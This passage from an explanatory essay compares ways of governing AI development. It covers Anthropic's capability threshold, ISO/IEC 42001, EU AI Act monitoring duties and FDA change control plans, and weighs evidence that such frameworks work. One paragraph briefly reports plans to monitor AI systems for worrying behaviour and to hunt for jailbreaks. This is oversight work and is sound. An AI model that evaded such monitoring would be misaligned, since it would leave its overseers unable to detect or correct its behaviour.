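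The drawback of using forecasts is that outsiders can hardly check them. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for automated AI research that auditors could check more easily. The rule is to measure progress, establish a baseline trend and then check whether a new model breaks it. A company would find this rule harder to interpret in its own favour, but the rule would probably take effect later. A policy that acts on either observations or expectations has the advantages of both, as long as outsiders can examine the forecasts when the company says it does not expect to cross the threshold.

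In this case Anthropic was cautious and declared the threshold met before it had observed a crossing. But the announcement may also have served its interests, since a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress.

A threshold also matters only as much as the actions attached to it. Under its policy, Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. It wants its internal tests to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

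None of these plans is to halt development. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following" on its own. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". The retailer would be in a similar position if it started discussing what a limit was for only after finding that B had crossed it, although Anthropic already had a list of plans and may have begun some of the work.

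### Rules that require a feedback loop

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules and can change them. Some standards and laws require an organisation to keep measuring a system and to respond to the results, but they differ widely in how much they let the organisation decide.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, Article 72 | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Makers of AI-enabled medical devices that choose to propose a plan |
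| What the organisation does | Measures, audits and improves its management of AI | Collects and analyses data on the system throughout its life | Agrees future changes and their tests with the regulator |
| Who sets the limits | The organisation | The organisation, within the Act's requirements | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA reviews them |
| When a result is bad | It corrects the problem and its cause | It takes corrective or preventive action | It doesn't release the change under the plan |

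The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work. The organisation decides what to measure, how and when, and records the results. It carries out internal audits, and top management reviews the findings at planned intervals. When something falls short of the requirements, the organisation has to correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

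The standard also calls for continual improvement of the management system, not directly of the AI. If the retailer has set its own objectives, measured the results and dealt with the shortfalls, an outside body can certify that it follows the standard, whether version B fails 5% of conversations or 15%. A business customer can infer from the certificate that the retailer is probably monitoring the failure rate, but still has to ask what the rate is.

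Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they are sold or put into service. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter IX* defines the purpose of this monitoring as finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so collecting the data and ignoring them would not serve that purpose. The retailer's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants would.

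Article 72 has the same timing problem as incident reporting under Article 73. By its wording, it has applied since August 2, 2026, but the requirements a provider would monitor against start only in December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028, as the Council of the EU (2026) explains. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* nonetheless lists August 2, 2026 as the start of the monitoring duty for one group of those products. A provider in that group would be wise to take legal advice before assuming it can delay monitoring.

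The July 2026 amendment also made the duty more flexible. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but the Commission will now publish guidance with a voluntary template. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the deadline for this guidance as September 2, 2027, three months before the main rules apply to stand-alone systems. Plans that fit each provider may be more useful than a form, but they will make it harder to compare failure rates between providers.

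Under another provision of the Act, a provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the main rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change makes the system subject to all the Act's requirements. A provider with an old, mediocre hiring system may therefore have a reason to avoid major improvements.

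The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tried to remove a similar disincentive. Manufacturers normally have to apply to the FDA again when they significantly change a device, which can discourage frequent updates to AI software. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. It can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

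According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the three parts of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describe the modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a held-out set, with the whole confidence interval above 90%, and do no worse than the original version on scans from any type of scanner. If a version missed any of these limits, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

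This comes closest to the retailer's table of rules, but an outside body also reviews the limits before anyone knows the results. The approach works only for changes a manufacturer can foresee. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, and a company that builds on another company's general-purpose model can seldom say in advance how the next version of that model will differ. The guidance itself is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a manufacturer that departs from a plan the FDA has authorised may need to submit a new application.

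The three rules could also complement one another. An FDA plan governs what must happen before an update, while Article 72 covers what happens afterwards, when patients or scanners may differ from those in the test. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether anyone in the organisation is responsible for connecting the two.

### Whether frameworks improve systems

All these rules are based on the assumption that organisations end up with better systems if they measure, document and review them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

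When NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, it said in *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) that its future work would include evaluating the framework and developing ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It also encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had made them better at managing risk. Most of the benefits NIST expects are changes in how organisations work, such as clearer documentation, a stronger risk culture and explicit go/no-go decisions about deployment. An organisation could make all of these changes without its systems failing any less often.

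NIST then commissioned a report on how to evaluate AI standards, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). Lane found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and described the literature on emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent". This is partly because the people who develop a standard often treat its publication as the goal. Lane also cites an earlier NIST finding that the main international committee on AI standards had no projects on measuring the effects of deployed AI on society.

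Lane, an economist, suggests first listing the steps by which a standard is supposed to have its effect: experts contribute time and knowledge, a committee drafts and publishes the standard, organisations adopt it, and their systems become more trustworthy or cheaper to build. Evaluators can then collect data on each step. If nothing improves, the data helps them tell whether the standard doesn't work or nobody uses it. Adoption is hard to measure because a company can download a standard, or even claim to follow it, without changing anything.

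To estimate a standard's effect, evaluators have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Suppose some companies adopt the standard, and the share of test cases their systems fail drops from 8% to 5% over the next year. Over the same year, the rate at other companies drops from 9% to 7%, because everyone has switched to better models. The adopters improved by three percentage points and the others by two, so the estimated effect of the standard is one percentage point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

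The estimate is right only if the adopters would otherwise have improved as much as the other companies did. Lane warns that this is doubtful when adoption is voluntary, because companies that choose to adopt may differ from the rest. A company may have hired a safety team in the same month it adopted a framework, and the team alone might have reduced the failure rate. Companies also often follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one.

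Relying on the companies' own records would add another problem, because a good framework should help a company notice more of its failures. If an adopter's true failure rate fell from 8% to 6% while the share of failures it found rose from 25% to 50%, its recorded rate would rise from 2% to 3%, and the framework would appear to have made the system worse. Evaluators can avoid this by giving all the companies' systems the same outside test before and after adoption.

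Researchers have compared adopters and non-adopters of ISO 9001, an older relative of ISO/IEC 42001 that applies the same cycle of measurement, audit and correction to the quality of a company's work. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel matched adopters with similar non-adopters. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster and paid more. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't remove every difference, since a well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive. The study also didn't measure whether the companies' products improved, which is the closest equivalent to the question about AI.

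Surgical checklists show how a procedure can have less effect when it becomes compulsory. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced a safety checklist. Ontario, Canada, later required its hospitals to report on their use of checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared death rates before and after 101 of those hospitals introduced one. The rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. The Ontario hospitals started from a lower death rate, so they had less to gain. Some staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist was meant to prompt.

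The same could happen with AI frameworks as laws and customers begin to require them. At the retailer, a completed release form would look the same whether the head of customer service had studied B's five new failures or signed without reading about them.

Lane notes that full evaluations can be expensive and that some investments take many years to show benefits. In agricultural research, the most common delay is 11 to 20 years. But failure rates can change within months, and a large company that already plans to adopt a framework could test its effect at fairly low cost. A company with 40 product teams, for example, could draw lots to decide which 20 start now and which 20 start a year later. At the end of the year, outsiders would run the same kinds of test on all 40 systems. Communication between the two groups would make the comparison less reliable, and the result would apply mainly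 to that company. But drawing lots would remove the largest doubt about comparisons with voluntary adopters, which is that they already differed from non-adopters.
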